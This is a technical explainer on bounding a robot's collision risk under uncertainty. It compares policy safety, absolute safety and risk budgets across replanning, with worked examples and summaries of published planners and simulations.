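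$$P(A \mid \pi, O) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every sequence of observations } O$$

Policy safety limits the largest of these probabilities instead of their average, so any policy that has it is also safe on average. The coin-flip policy fails, because after heads its risk is 1.5ε. (If sensor readings are continuous, each exact sequence has zero probability, so the condition can only hold for all sequences outside some set of total probability zero.)

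Averaging is still common in newer work. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), for example, deals with robots that are unsure what the objects around them are and where they are. It calculates the probability that the whole path is safe, but averages this probability over future observations.

### Three obstacles and a limit of 30%

A robot can also get around a risk limit by changing its plan. In an example from Axelrod and colleagues, a robot must pass three obstacles and may only follow plans with a collision probability of at most 30%. It passes the first safely and then switches to another route past the other two.

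| | First obstacle | Second obstacle | Third obstacle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at the start | 20% | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Plan after passing the first obstacle | about 0% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Both plans meet the limit, but the robot's risk over the whole run is much higher. If the collisions are independent, that risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 42.4%. If the robot can't hit both of the last two obstacles in the same run, the second plan's risk is exactly 30% and the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, which is the highest total possible with these collision probabilities.

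The published captions instead give the risk as 51% in the conference version and more than 65% in the journal version. These figures match $1 - 0.7^2$ and $1 - 0.7^3$, the risks of completing two and three separate plans at 30% each. But the robot in the example never completes its first plan, because it switches after taking only the 20% risk at the first obstacle. The example is still valid with the correct figure of 42%, since that is well above 30%.

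This is a different loophole from the coin flip. A limit on the average risk of the whole policy, including the switch, would forbid this policy, because its average risk is 42%. The policy is allowed only because the limit applies to each plan separately, as in RADIUS.

With more obstacles the risk keeps growing. Axelrod (2017), in *Algorithms for Safe Robot Navigation*, a master's thesis, considers a robot that makes a new plan with risk ε after every obstacle. If a share α of each plan's risk comes from the next obstacle, the probability of a collision within $n$ obstacles is

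$$1 - (1 - \alpha\varepsilon)^n$$

which approaches one. With a limit of 1% and half of each plan's risk at the next obstacle, it reaches 50% after about 138 obstacles and 99.3% after 1,000. Axelrod argues that this is close to how real robots behave, since they often get a better view of an obstacle as they approach it and then choose a less cautious path. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, prove a similar result for planners that look $N$ steps ahead. If every plan puts all its allowed risk into its first step, the total can be $N$ times what the designer intended.

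### Counting the risk already taken

Absolute safety closes this loophole by keeping a record of past risk. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a collision at time $t$, given what the robot knows at that time and given that it hasn't collided before. In continuous time this is a rate, such as 0.1% per second, which statisticians call a hazard. A policy is absolutely safe if, at every time $t$,

$$\int_0^t p_s\, ds + \int_t^\infty \mathbb{E}[p_s \mid \pi]\, ds \le \varepsilon$$

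The integral up to $t$ is the risk already taken, with each $p_s$ kept at the value it had at time $s$. The integral from $t$ onwards is the risk of the rest of the trajectory the robot currently plans to follow, given the information it has at $t$.

After the robot passes the first of the three obstacles, its recorded risk is 20%, which leaves 10%. The old route adds 5% + 5%, so the robot may continue on it. The new route adds 30%, which would bring the total to 50%, so the robot may not switch. If a better view of the obstacles then lowered the new route's risk to 8%, the robot could take it. Under absolute safety, a robot can therefore use new information about the obstacles ahead, but the risk it has already taken still counts toward the total, even though it survived.

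Axelrod and colleagues demonstrate this with the winding path from their earlier experiment. At the top of the path, a new observation of the large second obstacle shrinks its shadow, so the robot can certify a shorter path without exceeding its lifetime limit. They show only this one scene and do not report how much of the limit the robot had used.

### Why the record limits the lifetime risk

The proof is easiest in discrete steps. Let $p_t$ be the risk of step $t$ as the robot judges it just before taking the step, and set $p_t$ to zero if the robot has already collided. The probability that the first collision happens at step $t$ is then the average of $p_t$ over all runs. A run has at most one first collision, so adding these probabilities gives

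$$P(\text{collision}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[p_t] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t\Big]$$

Under absolute safety, the sum of $p_t$ is at most ε in every run, so its average over runs is also at most ε. The argument doesn't require independent errors, and it holds however the robot uses its observations to choose its actions.

This proof uses only the record of past risk. The other integral, which covers the rest of the plan, ensures that the robot can keep meeting the limit. Without it, a robot could use up its whole risk limit while driving fast towards a crate, and then exceed the limit even by braking, since braking also carries some risk.

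The record overestimates the true risk because it adds the conditional risks of the intervals without weighting them. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) derives the exact formula, which multiplies each interval's conditional risk by the probability of reaching that interval without a collision. For the robot that switches routes, the exact formula gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.1 = 42.4%, while the record gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 50%. The difference is negligible at realistic risk limits.

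### What the robot knows when it takes a risk

The definitions changed between the conference paper, the thesis and the journal paper:

| Version | What policy safety limits | Information used for $p_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 2017 | Risk under every sequence of observations | What the robot knows at time $t$ |
| Thesis, 2017 | Average risk | What it knew when it could last change the action |
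| Journal paper, 2018 | Risk under every sequence of observations | What it knows at time $t$, and that it has not collided |

The thesis thus uses the name "policy safety" for average safety, which the journal paper treats as a weaker condition.

The journal paper's condition that the robot has not collided matters most when errors persist from one check to the next. If the robot that faces a 0.1% risk at each of 600 checks has the same error throughout, it will survive every check if it survives the first. The condition makes $p_t$ 0.1% at the first check and zero afterwards, so the record correctly ends at 0.1%. Without the condition, $p_t$ is 0.1% at every check and the record reaches 60%.

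Computing a belief that accounts for survival is difficult. Frey and colleagues call it the "anthropic" belief, after the principle in cosmology that living things can only observe a universe that permits life. Suppose a drone estimates that it is 12.8 cm from a wall, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If it then learns that it hasn't hit the wall, it can rule out every position beyond the wall, and its expected distance rises to 14.8 cm. The remaining distribution is no longer Gaussian, so Frey and colleagues use a conservative approximation.

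*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) also starts from the hazard, and notes that the exact survival probability would require the joint distribution of all future collision events. It approximates the hazard from the collision probability at each instant, without conditioning on survival up to that instant. At each small time step, it multiplies the survival probability by one minus the collision probability at that instant. Over the 600 checks, this gives a risk of 45% even if the error never changes.

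The same problem affects robots that use shadows. The online algorithm by Axelrod and colleagues takes the past values of $p_t$ as given and adds the shadow bound for the remaining trajectory. Suppose a robot replans ten times while passing one crate, and each short stretch of its path just touches the crate's 0.1% shadow. If the robot computes the risk of each stretch from the shadow alone, it adds a total of 1% to its recorded risk. The true risk of hitting the crate is at most 0.1%, because the robot can hit it on any stretch only if the crate extends beyond that one shadow. Replanning more often would then make the robot needlessly more cautious.

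Axelrod's thesis has the better rule for timing, which is to compute $p_t$ using only the information available up to the last moment at which the policy could still have changed the action. Suppose a robot needs half a second to stop, and its camera shows only a tenth of a second before impact that it is about to hit a crate. If the risk was 1% when the robot could last have braked in time, $p_t$ stays at 1%. If $p_t$ instead used everything the robot knows at time $t$, it would jump to almost one just before the impact. The same would happen in every collision the robot can see coming, so almost no policy with any risk could be absolutely safe. The most sensible definition of $p_t$ combines the thesis's timing with the journal paper's survival condition.

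### Should past risk count at all?

Counting past risk can seem irrational because it can treat two robots differently when they would face the same danger. A robot that has just passed the first of the three obstacles is not allowed to take the 30% route, but a second robot that starts from the same place, with the same information and a new 30% limit, is allowed to take it.

The argument for counting past risk is that the limit applies to the whole run. An operator who sends out 1,000 robots with a 30% limit expects at most 300 collisions. If every robot that survives the first obstacle then switches to the riskier route, about 424 will collide, even though each decision after the first obstacle is within the limit when judged on its own.

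This means someone has to decide when a "lifetime" begins and ends, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If a delivery robot's total risk is limited to 1% over its working life and each trip carries a risk of 0.01%, it has to stop permanently after 100 trips. A limit for each trip would allow it to continue, but its total risk would grow with the number of trips.

### The aircraft and the two gates

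Axelrod and colleagues prove that every absolutely safe policy also satisfies policy safety. Their proof fixes a sequence of observations $O$, so that every $p_t$ becomes an ordinary number. They take the collision probability given $O$ to be the sum of the past and future integrals. Absolute safety keeps this sum within ε for every $O$, as policy safety requires.

Policy safety does not imply absolute safety. Absolute safety requires the robot to have a complete trajectory that is acceptable given what it knows now, whereas policy safety lets it put off the choice if it is certain to get the necessary information in time.

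For example, suppose a small aircraft is flying up a narrow canyon towards a barrier with two gates. Only one gate is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. The aircraft can't stop, and it needs 150 m to turn back. A light that shows which gate is open becomes visible 100 m from the barrier, which leaves enough room to steer to either gate. Flying through the open gate carries a 0.5% risk, and the limit is 1%.

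The policy of flying on, looking at the light and taking the open gate has a 0.5% risk whichever gate is open, so it has policy safety. It isn't absolutely safe, because between 150 m and 100 m from the barrier the aircraft can no longer turn back and doesn't yet know which gate is open. Any trajectory it could commit to in that stretch has a risk of about 50%.

If the light were visible from 200 m, the same flight could be absolutely safe. The aircraft's planned trajectory would turn back 150 m from the barrier, provided turning back was safe enough. Once the aircraft detected the light, it would replace that plan with a path through the open gate.

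### An opponent who can cut off the observations

Axelrod and colleagues introduce an information adversary to describe the difference exactly. This imaginary opponent knows the robot's policy, sees its observations as they arrive, and can stop them at any moment. It can't falsify an observation or move an obstacle. In the canyon, it would cut off the aircraft's camera just before the light came into view.

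The second theorem is that a policy with policy safety against this opponent is also absolutely safe. Suppose it weren't. Then at some time $t$, after some sequence of observations, the risk already taken plus the risk of the planned remainder would exceed ε. If the opponent ended the observations at that moment, the robot would learn nothing more about the obstacles and would follow its current plan to the end. Its total risk would then exceed ε, which contradicts the assumption of policy safety.

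The theorem matters even without an opponent. If observations can stop at any moment for an ordinary reason, such as a broken camera, policy safety already covers the sequences that end early, however rare they are. If the light in the canyon fails on one flight in a thousand, the policy's average risk rises only from 0.5% to about 0.55%, which is still within the limit. But the risk on the flight without the light is about 50%, so the policy no longer has policy safety. Policy safety therefore gives a robot whose sensors can fail at any time little more freedom than absolute safety does.

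Under absolute safety, the aircraft would have to give up a route with a 0.55% risk because of something that happens once in a thousand flights. Axelrod concedes in the thesis that absolute safety and the information adversary can be too restrictive, and hopes that later researchers will choose a definition to suit each application. However, the 0.55% figure is correct only if the light fails as rarely as assumed. Absolute safety protects the aircraft even if nobody knows how often the light fails.

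### What counts as an observation

Both theorems depend on what the sequence $O$ contains. Axelrod and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but it already affects their example with three obstacles. For the robot that switches routes, the probability of a collision depends on what $O$ reveals:

| What the observations reveal | $P(A \mid \pi, O)$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing about whether the robot has collided | 42% |
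| The robot has passed the first obstacle safely | 28% |
| The robot has hit an obstacle | 100% |

The risk of collision at the last two obstacles is 28% if the collisions are independent, and at most 30% if they aren't. So if the robot observes that it has survived, its past risk becomes zero and the policy appears to meet the 30% limit. The journal caption says survival is the new information in this example, yet concludes that $P(A \mid \pi, O)$ is above 30%. These two statements can't both be true if $P(A \mid \pi, O)$ is an ordinary conditional probability.

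A bump sensor causes the opposite problem, much as it did for the limit on sequences of beliefs. With a bump sensor, every collision produces observations that make the probability of collision one, so no policy with any risk of collision could have policy safety.

Later evidence can cause the same problem without a bump sensor. Suppose a robot passes a crate with a 1% risk of collision and detects no contact, then looks back and sees that the crate has moved. Given all its observations, it almost certainly hit the crate. The recorded risk is still 1%, because absolute safety never revises past entries. The policy can therefore be absolutely safe and still violate policy safety as written, which contradicts the first theorem. The proof wrongly treats each $p_t$, which the robot calculated at the time, as the probability given the whole sequence $O$.

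One way to repair the definition is to apply the limit to the record itself:

$$\sum_t p_t \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every sequence of observations}$$

Here each $p_t$ uses only what the robot knew when it could last change the action, and assumes no earlier collision. The papers don't use this definition of policy safety, but it gives the intended answer in all their examples. The coin-flip policy fails because its record reaches 1.5ε after heads, and the robot that switches routes fails because its record reaches 50%. The aircraft passes with a record of 0.5%, as long as the light never fails.

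Both theorems then hold. An absolutely safe policy satisfies the new condition because its record never exceeds ε. For the converse, the opponent again cuts off the observations at time $t$. The remaining values of $p_t$ must then sum to at most what is left of the limit. The probability of a future collision is no greater than this sum, so the policy is absolutely safe.

The new condition is harder to explain, however. Axelrod and colleagues recommend policy safety partly because it directly limits the probability of a collision over a lifetime. The new condition instead limits a sum of probabilities that the robot calculated at different times with different information, and this sum is not the probability of a collision given any one set of observations.

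### Checking the condition

A robot can check absolute safety as it goes because it needs only its record and the risk of its current plan. Axelrod and colleagues write that they do not know how to check policy safety efficiently. Checking policy safety directly means examining every sequence of observations in advance, which is feasible only for short plans.

Planners can instead sample these sequences and discard any action that leads to an unsafe belief. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* adds a second test of the belief at each step, after the action but before the observation. This test evaluates an action using what the robot knew when choosing it, much like the timing rule in Axelrod's thesis. The guarantee still covers only the observations the planner has sampled, and the method does not track past risk.

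*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) limits the collision probability of a whole run without listing observation sequences. It starts from the problem that repeated measurements make a false "free" reading more likely. If a detector wrongly reports an occupied place as free 1% of the time, with independent errors, a robot that takes up to 100 readings of that place and moves as soon as one is "free" has a 63% chance of moving into it.

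Their simulated robot moves on a grid of half-metre cells. Each reading $Z$ of a cell is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, and its mean is +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. The robot adds up the evidence

$$E = \sum \frac{2Z}{\sigma^2}$$

and certifies the cell as free once $E$ falls to $-\ln(1/\alpha)$, where α is the allowed probability of error for that cell. If the cell is actually occupied, the quantity $e^{-E}$ has an expected value of one after any number of readings. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ to at most α. The robot can therefore check the evidence after every reading and stop whenever it likes.

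Korchi and Waga allow a 5% risk for the whole run and divide it equally among the cells before the first reading. On a map of 512 by 512 cells, each cell gets a risk of about one in five million, and to certify a cell, $E$ has to fall to −15.5. With σ = 0.9, a reading of a free cell lowers $E$ by about 2.5 on average, so this takes about six readings. The robot enters only certified cells, so by the union bound the probability of a collision is at most 5%. Replanning doesn't renew any cell's share of the risk, so the trick with the three obstacles doesn't work here.

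In 324 simulated missions on 18 maps, the robot always reached its goal without a collision. It needed 123 scans per mission on average, compared with 224 for a robot that took four scans at every position. When both robots used the same route settings, the first took 71% fewer scans at the lowest noise level and 14% fewer at the highest.

This guarantee differs from policy safety because its 5% limit averages over the sensor noise and doesn't apply to each sequence of readings. Suppose obstacles surround the robot on all sides, so that any certificate for a neighbouring cell is false. In up to 5% of runs, misleading readings could still produce the certificates the robot needs to move, and it would drive into an obstacle. Given those readings, the risk is 100%. However, the limit holds on every map, so the robot doesn't need to know in advance how likely each arrangement of obstacles is.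 Policy safety applies to each sequence of readings but averages over the possible arrangements of obstacles, using the probabilities in the robot's belief. If that belief starts from a badly wrong assumption about where obstacles tend to be, policy safety no longer limits the real risk, while the limit by Korchi and Waga still holds.

Both guarantees hold only if the noise model is correct. When Korchi and Waga added a bias that stayed the same in every reading of a cell, their robot completed none of its 54 missions.

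## Keeping within a risk limit while replanning

Robots that move among people and vehicles may replan many times a second. The usual method is receding-horizon planning, in which the robot plans its next $N$ steps, carries out only the first, takes a new observation, and plans $N$ steps again. Certifying each plan therefore gives little assurance about the path the robot follows, which consists of the first steps of many different plans.

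Recent planners often do not even limit the total risk of a plan. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) and *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) both limit the collision probability separately at each time step of the current plan.

### How the risk can grow by a factor of N

Suppose a robot must drive for $T$ steps with a total collision risk of at most α. A natural choice is to allow each $N$-step plan a proportional share of that risk, $\alpha N/T$. If every plan spread its risk evenly, each step would carry a risk of $\alpha/T$, and the risks over $T$ steps would add up to α.

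Nothing makes the planner spread the risk evenly. Huang and colleagues point out that a plan may put its whole allowance into the first step and promise to take no risk afterwards. The robot carries out that first step, discards the rest of the plan along with its promise, and makes a new plan that does the same. Every step it actually takes then has a risk of $\alpha N/T$, so the total is

$$T \cdot \frac{\alpha N}{T} = \alpha N$$

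The total can't be higher, because no step can carry more risk than the plan it belongs to. With α = 1%, $N$ = 20 and $T$ = 1,000, each plan may have a risk of 0.02%, and the risks of the executed steps can total as much as 20%. The probability of a collision is slightly lower, at 18.1%, because the robot can crash at a later step only if it hasn't already crashed.

A planner that resets its risk limit each time it replans can exceed the original limit when the nearest opportunity is the most rewarding. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a racing car approaches two sharp curves and must keep its probability of crashing to at most 10%. Taking the first curve at 100 mph carries a 10% risk, as does taking the second at 90 mph, and 70 mph is safe in both. The car first plans to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph. After surviving the first curve, it replans with a new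 10% limit and takes the second at 90 mph. Its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

The example depends on the second plan still using the risk allowance for two curves when only one is left. With half that allowance, the car would have to take the second curve at 70. On a long track, reducing the allowance this way hardly helps, because it affects only the last few plans.

Limiting each plan's risk to $\alpha/T$ would keep the total within the limit, but a 20-step plan would then have only the risk allowance of a single step. The robot would also lose any allowance it didn't use on an easy stretch.

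### A budget that carries over from plan to plan

Huang and colleagues instead keep a running risk budget ρ, which starts at $\rho_0$. They call the algorithm Risk-Budget Receding Horizon Control, and it repeats these steps:

1. Look for the cheapest plan of $N$ steps whose total risk fits the remaining budget. The risk of each step includes the risk of making an emergency stop right after it.
2. If there is such a plan, subtract the risk of its first step and of a stop after that step, and carry out the first step.
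3. If there is no such plan, brake as hard as possible, or stay put if already at rest. This costs nothing, because the robot subtracted the risk of the stop one step earlier.
4. Add a small refill δ to the budget, take a new observation and update the belief.

In symbols, if $g(b_i)$ is the probability of being in collision in the predicted belief $b_i$, and $g_{\text{stop}}(b_i)$ is an upper bound on the risk of an emergency stop from there, the plan made at step $k$ has to satisfy

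$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{k+N} \big[\,g(b_i) + g_{\text{stop}}(b_i)\,\big] \le \rho_k$$

Suppose the budget is 1%, the next step has a 0.02% risk, and stopping after that step has a 0.03% risk. The robot subtracts the combined 0.05%, which leaves 0.95%. In the racing example, it would subtract 10% at the first curve and have nothing left for the second, so it would slow down to 70.

The algorithm ensures what Huang and colleagues call an interval risk bound:

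$$P(\text{collision between steps } 0 \text{ and } T) \le \rho_0 + \delta T$$

A limit for a single task has δ = 0, and a pure rate limit has $\rho_0$ = 0. The proof works because, between one successful plan and the next, a collision can happen only during the first step or during an emergency stop, and the robot has already subtracted both risks from its budget. The total subtracted can never exceed the total budget supplied, $\rho_0 + \delta T$. Collisions that happen while the robot is at rest don't count, a convention known as passive safety.

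Only the first step needs a strict calculation, in which the planner predicts the belief as if no new observation would arrive. For later steps, it may assume that the most likely observations will arrive. This is optimistic but harmless, because the robot recomputes the risk of each step before taking it. RADIUS, the highway planner by Liu and colleagues, also keeps a braking manoeuvre in every plan, but places it at the end. In Huang and colleagues' method, braking can begin after one step, so the robot can plan further ahead without committing itself for longer.

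The reserve for stopping makes the method cautious. A robot that subtracts 0.03% from its risk budget at each step, for a stop it never makes, will have subtracted 0.6% after 20 steps.

### Two simulated junctions and a real truck

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated trailer yards, where a planner chose the vehicle's speed along a fixed path. In the first scenario, another vehicle turned left at a T-junction. Both vehicles were 12.6 m long, the limit was 1% for the whole task, and the planner looked 25 seconds ahead and replanned every second. These are the results over 1,000 trials:

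| Planner | Collision rate | Navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Replans, ignoring future observations | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Replans, assuming the likeliest observations | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that only the optimistic planner in the third row violated the limit. The evidence is weak, because a planner with a true risk of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions in 1,000 trials about 8% of the time. The budget also helped little here. The planner that used it had a 0.6% lower cost than the planner in the second row and ten collisions instead of one, though both rates are acceptable under a 1% limit.

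The second scenario was harder. An articulated truck had to turn left behind another truck while a third approached, which had a 70% chance of turning right and would otherwise go straight. The limit was one in a million, which Huang and colleagues equate to about one collision per year of operation. (A year contains about 1.26 million periods of 25 seconds.) The risk budget reduced the cost by 9.6% compared with the planner that ignores future observations, so the budget made more difference at a realistic limit. None of the planners had a collision in 1,000 trials, but this only shows that each planner's risk is probably below 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the limit.

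Neither scenario could reveal the factor of $N$, because the planning horizon covered the whole task, and the first scenario had only one dangerous moment. The simulated vehicles also moved according to the same probabilities the planner used, so the tests couldn't detect errors in those probabilities.

Huang and colleagues then ran the planner on a real class 8 truck, the heaviest American category. It replanned 20 times a second while turning right into an aisle, with a virtual truck coming the other way. The initial risk budget was one in 100,000. The real truck stayed within its budget in all six plotted runs, three for each way the virtual truck could go. When the virtual truck turned, the real one used most of its budget at the turning point.

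### When no plan fits the budget

A planner is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan now ensures that it will have one at the next step, whatever happens in between. Ayton and Williams note that an ordinary receding-horizon planner lacks this property because it doesn't account for the risk of actions beyond its horizon. With Gaussian noise, an observation can also always make every option too risky.

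This can still happen, but the risk budget already includes the risk of one action, the emergency stop. Suppose the robot has reserved 0.03% for a stop, and its next observation has a 0.1% chance of revealing a truck so close that braking fails 30% of the time. If braking is otherwise safe, the average risk of a stop is 0.1% × 30% = 0.03%, the amount reserved. When the truck appears, the robot brakes. Its risk in that run is 30%, far above the 1% allowed for the task, but the average risk over all runs is still within the limit.

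The interval risk bound is therefore an average over observations and doesn't provide absolute safety. But the budget is stricter than an ordinary average limit as long as the robot can still choose. For example, it rules out the coin-flip policy because the risky plan exceeds the budget.

Some designs keep a plan available in other ways. *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2022) uses a backup controller and allows a step only if the backup could still take over afterwards. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) starts each new plan from the state the last plan predicted, instead of the actual state, so a bad measurement can't rule out every plan. The safety margins, computed in advance, must cover the difference between the two states, and the resulting guarantee holds for the whole run.

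*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the classical argument that an acceptable new plan can be made by removing the first command from the old plan and adding one at the end that keeps the system in a safe final region. The proof has to assume that this extended plan still satisfies the constraints, and the assumption is stronger if the bound on the effect of the noise is loose.

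*Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (Suganda and Hu, October 2026) proposes a planner that replaces its current plan when the predicted risk exceeds that plan's budget. If no alternative fits the budget, the planner takes the one with the lowest risk. This is sensible, but the risk is then above the limit, with no reserve to cover the excess. Suganda and Hu state that their certificate covers a fixed plan, not the robot's behaviour over many plans. In simulations with 30 moving obstacles, the robot replanned about 35 times per run, and the planner did not reduce later budgets to account for risk already taken. The robot collided in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 4 for the same safety filter without replanning. In a second test, where prediction errors changed during the run, replanning reduced collisions by 83%.

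### How often a safe plan turns dangerous

The believed risk of a plan changes with every observation, even if the plan itself stays the same. Let $A$ be the event that the robot hits something at any time while following a fixed plan, and let $M_t$ be the probability of $A$ given everything observed up to time $t$. Averaging over what the robot may observe next gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid \text{observations up to } t] = M_t$$

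A plan's estimated risk is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next sensor reading equals its present value. Suppose a plan to drive through the gap between two crates has a 0.1% risk, and there is a 1% chance that the next reading will raise this to 5%. The other 99% of readings must lower it to about 0.05% on average, because 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% is about 0.1%. If the robot expected its next reading to raise the risk on average, its current estimate would be too low.

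This limits how often a plan that starts out safe can come to look dangerous. Take all the runs in which the believed risk of the plan reaches 10% at some point. If the beliefs are correct, at least 10% of those runs end in a collision. Collisions happen in only 0.1% of all runs, so the believed risk can reach 10% in at most 1% of runs. In general,

$$P(M_t \ge \lambda \text{ at some time } t) \le \frac{M_0}{\lambda}$$

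This is Ville's inequality, which Korchi and Waga also use for repeated sensor readings. It holds however long the plan is and however often the robot observes its surroundings. If a plan starts with a believed risk of 0.1%, that risk reaches 1% in at most one run in 10, and 50% in at most one run in 500.

An operator can also use the bound to check the model. In 10,000 runs that each start with a 0.1% risk of collision, the estimated risk should reach 10% in at most about 100. If it reaches 10% in 500, the robot's probabilities are wrong, and the operator can find this out without waiting for collisions.

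Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, prove the averaging property for the probability of finishing a mission safely, and turn it into a rule for replanning. They assume that the robot knows its state. If failed missions count as zero, the remaining probability of safety stays the same on average under a fixed policy. After some disturbances it will fall below the original requirement, so a planner that insists on the original figure may find no solution. Wang and Gros therefore compare each new policy with the old one from the current state, and require

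$$P(\text{safe to the end} \mid \text{new policy}) \ge \gamma \cdot P(\text{safe to the end} \mid \text{old policy})$$

with γ at most one. This condition can always be met, because the robot can keep its old policy. With γ = 1, replanning never adds risk, so the bound of $M_0/\lambda$ still holds. A smaller γ allows the robot to give up some safety each time it replans. In their simulation, the first policy had to be safe with a probability of at least 98%, and γ was 0.99 for each of ten later plans, which guarantees 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or 88.6%. Out of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% were safe. Wang and Gros attribute the difference to their cautious method of computing each plan from samples.

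The rule keeps the average risk within the limit, but it can still allow a high risk after a particular observation, because the limit on the new plan rises with the old plan's risk. If a warning raises the old plan's risk to 30%, the new plan may also have a risk of 30%, even if a detour would have almost none. This is how the rover in the cave could keep heading into the tunnel after its sensor had reported rocks. A risk budget of 1% would have forced it to take the detour. When an observation lowers the old plan's risk, the rule with γ = 1 is stricter than a budget, because the robot can't add risk back by taking a shortcut.

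Wang and Gros's planner plans to the end of the mission. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a moving horizon and a system that runs indefinitely. At each future step, the new policy must be at least as likely to satisfy the limits as the old one, given the disturbances so far. This gives a guarantee for the system as it actually runs, even with unbounded disturbances such as Gaussian noise. If the old policy is certain to violate a limit at some step, the rule doesn't restrict the new policy there. The full method requires a linear system whose state can be measured directly, so a robot with a noisy camera would still need a way to handle uncertainty about its state. The limits apply to each step separately, and the method is demonstrated on temperature control in a building.

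### Lifetime limits and rates

If a robot has a total risk limit of 0.1% and takes a risk of one in a million per minute, it uses up its limit in 1,000 minutes, or less than 17 hours. To operate eight hours a day for ten years within the same limit, it would have to keep its average risk below 0.6 in a billion per minute.

A fixed limit therefore suits a task with an end. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on guessing the number of planning cycles in advance, even for a single movement of a robot arm. It allows a 0.1% chance in each cycle that the arm isn't where the model predicts. At six cycles a second, a ten-second movement uses 6% of risk out of a total limit of 10%. If the movement takes more cycles than guessed, the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also counts the obstacle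 risk only once, although the method limits that risk at each point separately, which doesn't bound the risk of a whole movement.

For a robot without a fixed end date, the refill δ turns the risk limit into a rate. At one in a million per minute, the bound on the probability of a collision rises by 0.1 percentage points every 1,000 minutes. It reaches 53% after a year of continuous operation and 100% after a million minutes, just under two years, at which point it no longer constrains the probability. The rate still limits the expected number of collisions to one per million minutes.

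The total risk added by refills is easy to misjudge because it depends on how often the robot replans. Huang and colleagues' algorithm adds a refill of one in a million each time the truck replans, which at 20 times a second comes to 7.2% per hour. After half a second, the refills equal the whole initial budget. This hardly matters in a short demonstration with a virtual obstacle, but it would be far too much for a working truck.

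The budget also has no upper limit, so it keeps growing while the robot is parked. With a refill of one in a million per minute, a robot parked for ten hours could then take a 0.06% risk on a single manoeuvre. The interval risk bound allows this because it only covers intervals that begin at the start of operation. Capping the budget at $C$ would limit the risk taken over any $L$ steps to at most $C + \delta L$. An operator could also add the refill per kilometre instead of per minute, so that the budget doesn't grow while the robot is parked.

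Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, set a risk budget over a sliding window, so old risk drops out and unused budget doesn't carry over. The budget counts bad steps, at which the car's safety margin is too small. When the number of bad steps in the window reaches a limit, the car switches from a permissive safety filter to a cautious one. A theorem gives the size of shortfall the car can tolerate. For example, if the margin decays by 5% per step and at most 5 steps in any 20 are bad, the margin at each bad step may fall below zero by up to 1.8 times the margin required at a good step.

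The theorem requires that no step is worse than this, and a filter can't ensure that if its estimate of a pedestrian's position is badly wrong. In the hardest simulations, where the pedestrian's position was uncertain by 5 m, 94% to 96% of 300 runs had no collisions. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the budget limits the number of bad steps, not the probability of a collision, but they show that avoiding collisions depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions.

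### Reckless early, timid late

A common-sense objection to risk budgets is that they make a robot's behaviour depend on its age. A new robot has its whole budget available, and a receding-horizon planner considers only the next $N$ steps. Because the constraint allows the planner to use the whole budget within those steps, it may use most of a lifetime's risk on a shortcut that saves ten seconds. Later, with little budget left, the same robot takes long detours around harmless obstacles. Letting it use at most half of its remaining budget each day would prevent it from ever running out, but a budget of 0.1% could shrink to about one in a million after ten days.

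One remedy is to limit how much of the risk budget the robot can use at each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a threshold for each action based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the current context. In the simplest version, a robot with a 1% risk budget for 1,000 steps may use 0.001% per step. If it has used only 0.2% by the halfway point, its allowance rises to 0.0016% per step. This keeps the robot from using too much of its budget early, but it may be unable to make a difficult crossing that requires most of the budget.

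A planner can do better if it accounts for how useful its remaining risk budget will be later. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the remaining budget part of the state, so a learning algorithm can consider it and rule out actions that would leave too little. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several earlier methods of this kind, including Sauté RL, which aims to stay within the budget on practically every run instead of on average.

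*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) lets the robot renew its budget in certain regions and always keeps a backup path that stays within the budget. Renewal makes sense for a battery but is harder to justify for collision risk, because reaching a safe place doesn't undo the risk taken on the way.

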